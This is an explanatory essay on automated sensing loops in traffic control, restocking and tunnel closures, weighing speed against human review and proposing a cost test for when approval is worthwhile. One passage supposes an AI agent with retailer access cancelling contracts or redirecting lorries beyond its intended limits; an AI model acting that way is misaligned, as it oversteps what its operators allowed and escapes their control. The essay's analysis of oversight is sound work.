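# Taking people out of real-time sensing loops in logistics and infrastructure: what is lost, and where human review is worth keeping

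## How a real-time sensing loop works and where people fit in it

A sensing loop is a repeating cycle in which a system measures conditions, decides what to do, acts, and then measures the result. A household thermostat is a small example. Larger loops now run traffic lights, stock orders, vehicle fleets and waste plants, and their software often decides and acts before anyone sees the decision. Supporters point to speed and lower cost. Critics fear that no one will be there to stop a mistake, or that the public will no longer debate what these systems are for.

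A loop works in real time when it acts on conditions before they change. The deadline depends on what the loop controls. A loop controlling a junction may have to respond within a second, while one ordering stock for a shop can usually wait many minutes.

At a traffic signal, a wire coil under the road detects each car that passes over it. If a few seconds go by without a car, the controller ends the green and gives it to the next road, where other coils detect the cars. In automatic restocking, a shop's tills subtract each sale from a stock record. When the record for milk drops below a set level, software orders enough to last until the following delivery, and the record rises again when the lorry arrives. In waste collection, a sensor under the lid of a street bin measures the distance down to the rubbish. Software plans the evening's route around the bins that are nearly full, then reads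 the sensors again after the round.

All of these loops act on a proxy for the quantity they are meant to track. A shop's stock system subtracts only the sales recorded at the till, so it still counts a stolen carton of milk as in stock and orders the replacement late.

### In, on and off the loop

*Algorhythmic governance* (Coletta and Kitchin, 2017) classifies city systems partly by the role people play in them, using terms from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons. A person is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person approves the action, as when a supermarket buyer signs each milk order. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in, as when the buyer scans the day's orders on a screen and occasionally cancels one. People are off the loop when nobody takes part while the system runs.

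These labels describe only the moment of action, and people do a good deal outside it. Someone decided that the shop should almost never run out of milk, even if that meant pouring some away, and someone capped the order size, which is the usual preset limit that a restocking system may not cross. A manager rearranges deliveries by hand when a flood closes the road to the depot, a technician replaces the broken scanner, and someone at a desk answers the customer who found an empty shelf three days running. A loop can have people in all these jobs with nobody in it or on it, and having an attentive operator doesn't guarantee that anyone hears complaints.

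### How Dublin's traffic lights set their own timing

Dublin's traffic signals are a working example of how these jobs fit together. Since 1989 the city has used the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System (SCATS), which the roads department of New South Wales developed in the early 1970s. SCATS adjusts the cycle, which is the time a junction takes to give every movement its turn; the split, which is the share of the cycle that each turn, or phase, receives; and the offset, which is the delay between greens at neighbouring junctions.

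McCann, in *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin* (2014), gives an engineer's account from inside the city council. SCATS works at three levels:

- **The junction.** A roadside controller ends a green early when traffic is light and skips a phase that nobody has requested.
- **The subsystem.** This is a critical junction together with its smaller neighbours. A regional computer gives them all the same cycle length and sets their splits and offsets.
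- **The system.** The software links neighbouring subsystems under conditions that staff have entered, such as a certain volume of traffic between them, so that drivers meet a run of greens. When the conditions lapse, it drops the link.

The upper levels depend on a number called the degree of saturation, which compares the traffic in the last green with the best flow that the detector has ever recorded in that lane:

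degree of saturation = (g − (T − t × n)) / g

Here g is the length of the green, n the number of vehicles, T the total time the detector was clear of vehicles, and t the average gap between vehicles when the lane was at its best flow. Suppose 12 cars cross in a 30-second green and leave 18 seconds of gaps between them. If the average gap at best flow is one second, 12 cars need only 12 seconds of gaps. Six seconds of the green were wasted, so the degree of saturation is 24/30, or 80%. A figure above 100% means the cars were closer together than at best flow, a sign of a queue. SCATS finds the best-flow figure by itself, starting from the first readings at a new site, and updates it whenever a lane does better. In the Australian state of Victoria, which uses the same software, detectors send measurements to the central computer at the end of every green, according to Transport Victoria's *Signal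 coordination and automation*.

SCATS calculates the cycle length from saturation. In one of McCann's examples, staff had set it to run a 100-second cycle at 88% saturation and a 120-second cycle at 96%. A reading of 90% is a quarter of the way between the two, so the calculated length was 105 seconds. SCATS then adjusted this for demand in earlier cycles, giving 112 seconds, two seconds shorter than the previous cycle.

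The software chooses the split by comparing small changes. Suppose phase A has 56% of the cycle and runs at 82% saturation, while phase B has 44% and runs at 70%. The software predicts each phase's saturation if one, two or three percentage points of the cycle moved in either direction. Moving three points to A gives predicted saturations of 78% and 75%, the closest to balance of all the options, so the next cycle gives A 59% and B 41%.

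These calculations run without a person, but staff decided much of what goes into them. In Dublin, only main-road approaches can trigger a longer cycle, and all cycle time above a set threshold goes to one phase, normally the main road's. Engineers can also weight the readings from any approach. With a weight of 80, a road counts for 80% of its measured saturation.

Pedestrians can call a crossing phase by pressing a button, but the saturation figure comes from vehicles alone, so on McCann's description forty people waiting at the kerb have no more effect than one. In *Why won't Transport for NSW share SCATS Traffic Signal Phasing Data?* (2025), the Sydney campaign group WalkSydney blames long waits on the city's junctions not counting pedestrians, and objects that the state does not publish its signal timings.

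In Dublin, a limit on the length of traffic-signal cycles protected pedestrians from long waits. Coletta and Kitchin report that cycles could run from 40 to 130 seconds (McCann gives 120 as the usual maximum) but in practice rarely left the range between 60 and 80. An official told them that if every junction ran at 120 seconds and the main road took the extra time, a person on a side road might wait about 80 seconds, "which is a very long time". Longer cycles could have been justified by the software's own measure, but people kept them shorter because they cared about how long pedestrians waited, which the measure left out.

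### The control room

Operators watch the traffic lights day and night from a room in the council's offices on Wood Quay. When Coletta and Kitchin studied it, the room received images from 380 cameras, readings from about 800 road sensors and the positions of some 1,000 buses. The researchers call this arrangement human-on-the-loop because the lights change automatically, but an operator can alter the timings or override them.

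Staff program minimum green and red times into SCATS, following a national manual. If an operator tries to go below a minimum, SCATS discards the change and restores the original setting, so a rule that engineers wrote in advance overrides a person who is looking at the road.

Operators could review only a small fraction of the signal timings. Around the time of McCann's paper, the system covered more than 750 junctions, which at 60 to 80 seconds a cycle makes between 34,000 and 45,000 cycles an hour. *The Heartbeat of Fieldwork* (Coletta, 2021) puts the core staff at four operators and a supervisor, spread over the day and night shifts. Coletta writes that SCATS adjusts the timings "without human oversight". The earlier on-the-loop label still holds for the network as a whole, but operators were off the loop for nearly every individual change.

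Staff focused on problems. During an interview in November 2016, the supervisor noticed on a screen that a tram had stopped in the middle of a busy junction, blocking traffic both ways. He called out the camera number, and an operator across the room began considering whether to override the lights. The tram moved off five minutes later. On a quiet Saturday that July, a taxi driver phoned to report that somebody had moved the barriers at some roadworks, which SCATS had no sensor to detect. The operator tried to reach the crew and, when nobody answered, made a note to call again. O'Connor, in *Dublin City Councils Traffic and Incident Management Centre Systems and Applications Upgrade*, confirms that in this period the council found incidents by watching cameras and monitoring calls and social media.

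People also reviewed the system on a slower schedule. Senior managers met every two weeks to judge whether the configuration still suited the city. Area engineers received complaints from residents, councillors and organisations, and surveyed the junctions in question. This work could fall behind. In 2017 the councillor who chaired the transport committee told Dublin Inquirer, for its article *Who, or What, Decides the Rhythm of Dublin's Traffic Lights?*, that about six months earlier each area of the city had had a backlog of hundreds of traffic queries, and that the chief executive had since appointed new engineers to clear them.

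The loop also has a fallback for when the system stops or loses its data. If a junction loses contact with the regional computer, its controller reverts to timings stored at the roadside. Software checks for alarms and reports some faults automatically, and staff can log others after a call from the public.

### What has changed since

These accounts describe Dublin between about 2014 and 2017, and the system has grown since. Karen Hosie, a council traffic manager, lists more than 980 sites in slides with figures running to 2024. Two programs that McCann described in 2014 were still working alongside it. One tracks buses by satellite and changes the lights for them when preset conditions hold, and the other reports equipment faults automatically. In a contract notice, Dublin City Council (2026) says the signals depend on continuous real-time communication with the central system.

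The limits on the cycle have also changed. The council shortened cycles during the pandemic to reduce pedestrian waits, then later lengthened them again. By spring 2026, a spokesperson was giving 100 to 120 seconds as the usual maximum. Cycles may still usually stay under 80 seconds, but the 60-to-80 range is not a reliable description of the city today.

Dublin Inquirer's *Frustrated by longer wait for green man at Blackhorse junction* describes people near a tram stop who gave up waiting and dashed across between moving cars. The light took about 150 seconds to turn green. The council had accidentally lengthened the wait when it altered the junction for the trams, about six weeks earlier according to one cyclist. Staff shortened the wait once they realised, though on the day of the report it still varied from under 30 seconds to nearly 180. Automatic fault reports are little help in a case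 like this, because the equipment had not failed. The lights were following a bad setting, and it took someone at the kerb, or someone who listened to them, to notice.

Hosie's slides describe a broader problem of rebalancing between SCATS's goals and the city's. The city's development plan puts walking, cycling and public transport above private cars, and each of these tends to need its own signal phase. Irish traffic law adds to the difficulty because it does not let a pedestrian crossing run at the same time as vehicle traffic.

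### Review and debate

Human involvement takes two forms, review and debate, and a system can lose either one while keeping the other. In review, a person checks a particular decision, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. In debate, the people affected by the system or responsible for it argue over what it should aim at and whose interests count.

Dublin officials reviewed the city's pandemic traffic-light settings with little formal debate. The council had cut pedestrian waiting times by June 2020, and it estimated in a report that this change, along with automatic push buttons, had reduced the signals' capacity for vehicles by about 40% (Dublin Inquirer, *Why Do Some Roads Need "Refuge Islands" for Walkers?*). After watching congestion build up, officials reversed part of the change. They raised the minimum cycle from 50 to 60 seconds and the maximum from 90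 to 100, or 110 at peak times, according to an email released under freedom of information law. Dublin Inquirer's *The Council Is Making Pedestrians Wait a Bit Longer to Cross* quotes a council spokesperson, who gave traffic volumes and delays to public transport as the reason, and a councillor, Mannix Flynn, who said that no policy change on traffic lights had come before councillors. Drivers complained in the press that greens were too short, and a campaigner replied to them on the radio station Newstalk, but this did not oblige anyone to put the choice between drivers and walkers to a vote.

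Sydney had a similar case in January 2018, when the state transport agency cut the longest cycle in the city centre from 110 to 90 seconds and monitored the effects for three months. According to Better Streets' *Green Lights More Often*, the agency's documents record pedestrian waits at least 18% shorter at every measured site and bus times unchanged or better on most streets. The public learned of these results only years later, after a Better Streets member filed an information request. Until then, residents who wanted the same change on their own streets had no results to cite. Better Streets campaigns for walkers and chose which findings to highlight, so its summary may flatter the scheme, but there is little doubt that engineers reviewed their decision carefully.

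In other cases, people debate a setting but do not review each use of it. Dublin's transport committee, for example, has discussed how long the amber man should last at crossings. Dublin Inquirer reports that a council manager, Brendan O'Brien, proposed lengthening only the amber, replacing an earlier proposal to lengthen both amber and green. He argued that safety depends on the amber, which has to cover a person who steps off the kerb at the last moment of green. Controllers will apply whatever length the city chooses without anyone checking each use. It is hard to see what such a check would add, since people made their useful contribution earlier, when they debated the length.

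Political debate can also turn into a discussion of technical details. In December 2025 a councillor in neighbouring South Dublin moved that the county adopt a policy of pedestrian priority at traffic lights. South Dublin County Council (2025) replied in writing that it already had a robust procedure, and listed settings such as a six-second wait when no traffic is present and a maximum of 36 seconds in heavy traffic at stand-alone crossings. Those settings matter to pedestrians, but they do not settle how much drivers should give up for them. According to The Echo's *Calls to improve traffic lights to make road safer for pedestrians*, the council has since said that it intends to take a policy to its transport committee. Kitchin's wider criticism of real-time government concerns this treatment of political questions as technical ones.

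### Loops that never had a reviewer

Many loops never had a person approving every action, though talk of taking people out of the loop can suggest they did. A float valve has always refilled its cistern unattended. Before Dublin had adaptive signals, a council traffic controller watched the streets, kept detailed logs and decided on fixed timings, which the lights repeated whether or not any cars came. SCATS replaced the controller's judgment about the timing plan, but nobody had been reviewing each change of the lights. Working out what was lost to automation in a particular place therefore requires knowing what people there used to do.

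Newer software changes two things, and the first is how the rule is made. An engineer who wonders why a Dublin light stayed green can work through the saturation formula by hand and find the reading, weight or limit responsible. SCATS calibrates itself, but only by filling in a number in a formula that people wrote. With a learned model, developers choose the training data and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure then adjusts a large number of internal values until the model scores well. Nobody writes the resulting rule down, so a reviewer can test how the model behaves but cannot simply read the rule to see why. Signal control is moving in this direction. Dubai Media Office's *RTA's Traffic Signal System Upgrade* describes a new central system with artificial intelligence and predictive analytics, and credits the upgrade with improving traffic flow by 16% to 37% on several corridors.

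The second change is the range of actions. A traffic signal can lengthen a green, shorten it or skip a phase, and a few minimum times rule out the dangerous combinations. An AI agent, meaning software that plans its own steps towards a goal and uses other programs to carry them out, can do far more. With access to a retailer's systems, it might order more milk, but it might also switch supplier, cancel a contract or redirect lorries from another shop. A cap on order size would not stop it from cancelling a contract. Whoever sets an agent's limits has to think of the possible actions first, and there are many more of them than at a junction.

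## The case for letting the system act alone

Supporters of letting a system act alone start from the fact that approval takes time, and traffic keeps arriving while someone decides. They include the engineers who build adaptive traffic signals and, among lawyers, Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania, who with several co-authors has defended automated decisions by government. They argue that some decisions must be made before a person could review them, that there are too many to review, and that people tire and disagree with one another. They add that slow decisions harm people too, and that critics should compare a system with the imperfect human decisions it replaces.

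### Speed and volume

Some adaptive traffic signals make decisions faster than anyone could approve them. Surtrac, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers installed in Pittsburgh in 2012, can revise a junction's plan every second. According to *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013), the software may have less than half a second to decide whether to extend a green. If it decides too late, the junction uses a default length the software worked out earlier. A newer controller in San Anselmo, California, runs up to ten traffic simulations a second, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026).

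Dublin's operators could review only a small fraction of the signal cycles, and newer systems can decide more often than once a cycle. The Beijing government's *关于《海淀区双智城市交通示范应用场景项目方案（征求意见稿）》起草说明*, a note on draft terms for a project in the city's Haidian district, specifies at least 100 candidate timing plans per junction every ten seconds, from which software picks the best. With the minimum of 25 junctions, the software would make 9,000 choices an hour. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each, the district would need 25 reviewers working day and night.

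### Human decisions as the baseline

*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) lists ways officials go wrong. Tired people react slowly and forget things, most of us favour evidence for what we already believe, and committees suppress dissent to reach agreement. American officials who handle disability claims differ markedly in their results. A single program would at least apply the same rule to everyone, and an agency may find it easier to correct one program than to retrain hundreds of staff.

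The paper also cites estimates that algorithms could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% with no rise in crime, and could help inspectors find up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules. Both are projections, and neither decision has to be made within seconds. A judge or an inspector could read an algorithm's advice before acting, so the estimates are better evidence for using algorithms than for letting them act alone.

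Critics often object that nobody can see why a learned model decided as it did, but Coglianese and Lai answer that human judgment is a black box too. Because the law does not expect officials to explain their decisions completely, the two think an agency could usually satisfy a court by describing in general terms how its program works and what data it uses. *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai 2022) goes further and describes human thought and committee procedure as algorithms, which fail and are far from transparent.

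This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people's decisions are transparent, but it is less convincing about what happens after a mistake. An official can answer a follow-up question, however imperfectly, and a colleague at the next desk might have decided differently. The consistency claimed as an advantage also means that a thousand junctions running the same model share its mistakes.

The comparison with existing practice is better supported, at least for traffic. Software at a junction usually replaces an old timing plan, as it did in Dublin. American agencies often reassess such plans only every two to five years, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Pilot Deployment of a GPS Data-Informed Traffic Signal System in Michigan* (2026). In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, the engineer Aleksandar Stevanovic estimated that only about 4% to 5% of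 American signals adapt to traffic. A driver held at an empty junction may therefore be waiting because of a decision someone made years ago.

Such waits are short, but they affect many people. In Portland, Maine, Surtrac saved each traveller an average of 17 seconds at a busy group of three junctions. Traffic Technology Today puts the total at almost 156 hours each business day. A machine that sorts waste by itself may also spare workers dangerous jobs.

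Insurers have made the same kind of comparison for vehicles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million miles by Waymo's driverless taxis with roughly 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places and years. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, but its rate in Austin was higher than human drivers'.

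Supporters also suspect that some resistance has little to do with performance. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) discuss the tendency to prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better at a specified goal. But even if a signal system performs well on the goal its owners chose, someone may object to it because they disagree with that goal.

### The Pittsburgh pilot

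Surtrac treats a junction as a scheduling problem. Cameras detect approaching vehicles, and the software groups them into clusters, such as a queue or a line of cars travelling together. Each cluster is a job, and the junction is the single machine that processes them. Using a forecast of the next 120 seconds, the software looks for the order that causes the least total delay and sets the green times to match. It then sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the cars heading their way. The existing signal controller still enforced minimum and maximum greens, although the team raised the maximums to allow longer phases.

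The developers tested Surtrac themselves at nine junctions in the East Liberty neighbourhood. They drove the 12 busiest routes and recorded the trips with a phone's GPS. They made 12 runs under the old signals in March 2012 and 12 under Surtrac that June, spread over four periods of the day, plus one Friday rush-hour run under each. Weighted by traffic, travel time fell 25.8% and waiting time fell 40.6%.

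The old signals were a reasonable baseline. Eight of the junctions had rush-hour plans that engineers had optimised with software and installed in early 2011, and they responded to detectors at other times. But redevelopment had drastically changed the area's traffic, so some of the gain may have come from replacing outdated plans. Traffic was about 5% heavier in June, which if anything put Surtrac at a disadvantage.

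Despite the average improvement, four of the 12 routes did worse on at least one measure in both rush hours and in the evening. The team timed only vehicles, and said it was still working on quicker service for pedestrians who press the button.

### Beijing and Shanghai

Haidian's results came out in June 2026. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that the system ran at 19 junctions and could lengthen a green by 1 to 15 seconds when traffic was congested. At 13 of them, vehicle speeds rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%. The article describes the alternative as lights on fixed timing around the clock, which is an easier baseline than Pittsburgh's. It does not say who took the measurements or which dates they compared. Gong (2026), in *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter*, names the company, ZKBRAIN, but gives no performance figures.

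The draft terms offered up to 26 million yuan, half of it payable only after the project passed an acceptance check. That check had targets for the number of junctions, timing plans and cameras, but none for travel time. A gain of about a fifth is believable given the baseline, but the public evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from Pittsburgh fourteen years earlier.

Zhang, An and colleagues (2026) describe another Beijing district, Tongzhou, in *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)*, a case study for a United Nations smart-city programme. They report that average vehicle speed rose by 15.6% and travel time on main roads fell by 32.5%. Two of the four lead authors work for city bodies. A 32.5% cut in travel time means that cars on those roads moved about 48% faster. Unless the two figures came from different measurements, main roads gained far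 more than the average, and other roads gained little or slowed down.

Yang (2026) reports that, according to an outside navigation company, average speed at 360 junctions in Shanghai rose from 21.87 to 24.53 kilometres an hour. That is a rise of about 12%, slightly less than the 12.9% that the police announced. At first the model wrongly classified cars waiting for pedestrians as congestion. The police compiled more than 6,000 typical cases of vehicles held up in a junction, and over five rounds of training the accuracy of the model's alerts rose from 84.4% to 96.7%. The model produces timing plans, but it is not clear whether officers approve them before they take effect, so Shanghai may not be an example of a system acting alone.

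### What outside evaluations add

Broader studies have tended to find smaller gains. Florida's transport department commissioned a before-and-after study of eight corridors, which found that travel time fell by 9.36% overall, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Implementation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology in Florida* (2021). *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) covers methods that give green to the traffic movement with the greatest imbalance between the queue behind the light and the queue beyond it. In one field test, at a junction in Jerusalem, travel time fell by about 4% compared with the old fixed timing. According to the review, most studies still rely on simulation, and large, long field trials remain scarce.

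The most careful recent evaluation, *Safety Evaluation of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Kitali, 2025), used crash data from 2011 to 2018 for 42 adaptive junctions in Florida and 47 similar ones without the technology. At the adaptive junctions, the average fell from about 33 crashes a year to 20, a drop of 39%. But cities often upgrade a junction after an unusually bad spell, when crashes would fall anyway. The researchers used the comparison junctions to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the new signals, and attributed a 5.2% reduction to the technology. Crashes that killed or injured someone fell by 4.2%. At junctions with fewer than 44,000 vehicles a day, total crashes did not fall.

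The gap between 39% and 5% is a reason for caution about every simple before-and-after figure, including those from Pittsburgh and Beijing. Travel time does not behave exactly like crashes, but cities tend to choose their worst junctions for signal pilots too. The evidence suggests that adaptive signals usually help, but that the large percentages in announcements come from favourable places.

### A signal phase, a restocking order and a road closure

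Nearly the whole argument for letting the system act alone applies to a single signal phase. Each decision lasts seconds, the system makes thousands an hour, and no person reviewed them before. The argument applies less well to the timing rules, because staff can spend weeks on those.

A restocking order is less urgent. It only has to reach the supplier before that day's deadline, so the speed argument mostly fails. The volume argument holds even without the claim that AI agents can beat human teams at restocking. In a chain of 200 shops with 10,000 products in each, checking every product once a day, at five seconds apiece, would take about 2,800 hours. But a buyer could spend half an hour on the fifty largest or strangest orders while the rest go out without review.

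Road closures are rare enough for a person to review each one, but some are urgent. If water is rising in an underpass, the system should close it at once, because a needless detour does far less harm than letting a driver drown. Reopening it can wait until someone has checked a camera. Consistency is also harder to promise for closures. Coglianese and Lai advise against automation where there are too few past cases to learn from or where conditions change faster than an agency can retrain the model, and both can be true of floods. Zhang and colleagues concede that Tongzhou's system could handle special situations better.

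People can prepare some responses in advance. In Tees Valley, in north-east England, software detects disruption on the roads and, with no human involvement, applies what its supplier, Aimsun, calls "proven responses" (*Award-winning Digital Twin Cuts Delays and Improves Bus Reliability for Tees Valley*, 2025). Aimsun reports that delays fell by nearly 14% in summer trials.

When a decision can wait an hour, speed is no longer a reason to let the system act alone. In Boston, Google's Project Green Light recommends new signal timings and city staff decide whether to apply them. The Massachusetts Municipal Association reports that INRIX, a traffic analytics company working with the city, found delays down 13.5% on average. According to Google, engineers can put a recommendation into effect in as little as five minutes. At that speed, all 114 of the junctions that Boston changed would have taken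 under ten hours of work. Fully automatic control might have reduced delays further, but the city replaced its outdated plans and got a large improvement while keeping the power of approval.

### Rare, large failures

Average gains are little guide to the risk of rare disasters, and the trials are too short to measure it. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that a citywide fault happens less than once a decade would therefore take about 30 years without one. Adding junctions does not shorten that time by much if they all run the same software, because one fault could affect them all at once.

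Averages can even hide a failure while it is happening. If a traffic signal controller leaves a long queue stuck outside the road network, the average travel time of the cars inside may look excellent. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026), a simulation study of signals during road incidents, separates vehicles that enter the network from those that never get in. Its main measure therefore counts the delay of every vehicle that was due to set off.

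Supporters can fairly reply that human decisions also fail rarely but badly. Coglianese and Lai cite the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, after fatigue and group pressure affected the decision to launch, though they do not claim that software would have prevented it. Human approval would not stop every disaster either. Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, describes American researchers who showed at real junctions that an attacker could freeze the lights or change their timing. An attacker with that access could bypass an operator's approval, so better security would help more than another approval step.

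The most important consideration is how much harm a single bad decision can do. Coglianese and Lai would accept a few more errors in sorting letters in return for a large saving, but not in spotting safety risks on an oil rig. At a junction, preset limits still apply, so a bad signal phase normally delays people. Closing the only road to a hospital could kill someone, and a good average speed across the city would not make up for that.

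## The case for a person's approval at the points that matter

Supporters of approval at chosen points agree that nobody should sign off on each green light. They want a person's approval only for the few decisions where one mistake could do great harm, such as closing the only road to a hospital. They want that person to understand the decision and be able to refuse it.

### Meaningful human control

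The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners worried that a soldier who presses a button on a machine's advice may control very little. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. That theory holds that people control an act when it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons.

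The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helped design or operate the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible.

Suppose routing software diverts a chlorine tanker around a traffic jam and onto a road that passes a primary school just as the children are leaving. The haulage firm and the people on that road have a strong reason to keep chlorine away from crowds. Tracking holds if that reason affects the route, for instance because the software has data on the cargo and on school hours and holds the tanker back. If the software only minimises driving time, tracking fails, even on a day when the quickest road is empty, because the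 software would have chosen the same road with children on it.

A dispatcher who knows about the school can make up for the software's omission by refusing the diversion. A dispatcher whose screen shows only the new arrival time can't do this, so their approval adds nothing to the decision.

Tracing depends on who understood the system beforehand. If the firm's safety manager wrote the rules for dangerous cargo, tested them on past journeys and knows that she will have to answer for them, tracing holds even if she is asleep when the tanker turns off the motorway. But if the software company expected the haulier to enter the cargo restrictions, the haulier assumed they were built in, and a dispatcher in his first week clicked "accept", tracing fails. A person approved the route, but nobody understood that the software ignored the cargo.

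Either condition can hold without the other. Software trained on the routes of experienced tanker drivers might avoid schools without anyone at the firm knowing. Or a manager might know that the software ignores schools and use it anyway because it is cheap. She would be to blame for an accident, but the system would still not be under meaningful human control.

Approval is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control. This is a useful correction to the idea that having a person in the loop is enough to ensure control. But responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees, and the haulier still has to decide which diversions a dispatcher should see and what the dispatcher needs to judge them.

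### What the reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, took up the reviewer's side of the problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It adopts four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues, who consider all of them necessary for effective oversight. For the dispatcher, they come to this:

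- There is a working way to stop the tanker or change its route.
- The screen shows what the dispatcher needs to judge the diversion, including the cargo and the road.
- The dispatcher has real authority to refuse, without fear of punishment for a late delivery.
- The dispatcher is trying to prevent harm, and not just to keep the lorries on time.

Organisations can easily meet the first condition and fail the others. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged changes or banned them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to demand repayments, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but their targets rewarded volume and many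 passed the notices on without a proper check. A dispatcher with a delivery target is under similar pressure.

Reviewers also need enough time, and how much depends on the question. The EDPS contrasts checking that a photograph shows a person driving, which is quick, with judging whether the driver committed an offence. If a council allows only a few seconds for each, its reviewers will do only the first properly.

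The EDPS does not regard human review as a remedy for a bad system. An organisation that relies on a reviewer to catch errors may test its software less before using it, and so leave more errors to catch.

### What marks a key point

In a companion report on AI agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) accept that people cannot approve every step of a long task. They recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. They also report that Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, names four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the system, and limits set by the user.

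These recommendations concern agents, but they also apply to sensing loops. A decision deserves closer review if it could cause irreversible harm, has high stakes, arises in unfamiliar conditions, penalises a person, or changes the system's goal or limits.

Irreversibility matters because it rules out a later correction. A bad split of green time at a junction lasts one cycle, but a treatment plant can't take back untreated sewage it has released into a river. Engineers can sometimes make an action reversible so that it doesn't need a reviewer. Bengio and colleagues cite Google Cloud's proposal for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. A retailer could get a similar effect by holding a supplier's cancellation notice for a day before sending it.

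High-stakes decisions are often irreversible, but not always. For example, a warehouse that sends a week's stock to the wrong region can get it back, though at great expense.

The system is more likely to be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and it may give no sign of it. The EDPS points out that software may detect its own uncertainty and still carry on, unless someone has built in a way to hand the decision to a person. It is safer to trigger human review with something that does not depend on the system's confidence, such as a river level above any in the training data or a street festival that the council has entered in a calendar.

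A penalty, unlike a delay, singles someone out. A waste company might use cameras on its lorries to spot the wrong materials in a household's recycling, then stop collecting from that address. This does less harm than a flooded tunnel, but the household may have an explanation that no sensor records, such as a neighbour using its bin. The EU's AI Act will also require that people can override certain high-risk systems.

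Changes to goals or limits deserve attention because one such decision governs thousands of others. When Dublin's engineers raised the minimum and maximum cycle lengths, they affected every pedestrian in the network for months. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) call this kind of authority "human-in-command", meaning people keep the final say over the system. Below that level, they put a person in the loop for medium- and high-risk decisions and on the loop for low-risk ones. Sorting by risk alone can mislead, though, because for some of the riskiest decisions, waiting for a person causes the damage.

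### A test for whether review pays

Simple arithmetic can help settle which decisions to review. If p is the chance that the system's decision is wrong and L is the loss if a wrong decision goes ahead, the expected loss without a reviewer is p × L.

A reviewer catches a wrong decision with probability d, which leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L. But reviewers also make mistakes of their own. Let f be the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct decision, M the loss from doing so, and c the cost of the review itself, including any harm from the delay. The expected loss with a reviewer is then

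p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × M + c

Review pays when this is less than p × L, which simplifies to

p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × M + c

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the harm and expense the reviewer adds. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Decision | p | d | L | f | M | c | Harm prevented | Harm and cost added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
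| Routine milk order | 2% | 50% | £40 | 1% | £20 | £0.60 | £0.40 | £0.80 |
| Closing a tunnel overnight for a suspected fan fault | 10% | 60% | £300,000 | 2% | £500,000 | £500 | £18,000 | £9,500 |
| Closing the tunnel because of smoke | 10% | 60% | £50,000 | 2% | £20 million | £100,000 | £3,000 | £460,000 |
| Reopening the tunnel after smoke | 5% | 60% | £20 million | 2% | £20,000 | £10,000 | £600,000 | £10,380 |

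Reviewing the milk order takes a buyer on £18 an hour two minutes, which costs 60p and prevents 40p of waste on average, so the order is better placed without review. If L and M grow in proportion to the order and nothing else changes, review starts to pay when the order is about three times as large.

The overnight closure, by contrast, is worth checking. The software has inferred from air readings that a ventilation fan is failing, and a needless closure would send the city's traffic on a longer route. A duty engineer has half an hour to look at the readings and ring the tunnel. This check prevents £18,000 of loss on average and adds £9,500 in costs.

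If there is smoke in the same tunnel, it should close at once, because even a three-minute check would let more drivers in. As with the flooding underpass, a person should approve only the reopening. The stakes are high in both tunnel closures, but the one without smoke can wait for a person's approval.

Managers will seldom know p, least of all in unfamiliar conditions, but they can work out how high it must be for review to be worthwhile. For the reopening, review is worthwhile if the software is wrong more than about once in 1,150 times, and few operators could show that theirs is wrong less often than that. For the overnight closure, the threshold is about 5.5%, which is close enough to a plausible error rate that the engineers would need real data to decide.

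#### When the reviewer catches almost nothing

The case for review fails when d is near zero. If d is exactly zero, the left side is zero, so no review with any cost is worthwhile, however large L is. Even the reopening isn't worth checking if the reviewer catches only one bad reopening in a hundred, because the harm prevented falls from £600,000 to £10,000.

All four of the EDPS's conditions affect d. A dispatcher who can't see the cargo, or who is afraid to refuse, will approve the bad diversion along with the good ones. Skilled reviewers can miss errors too. In an experiment described by the EDPS, radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the software's suggestion was wrong.

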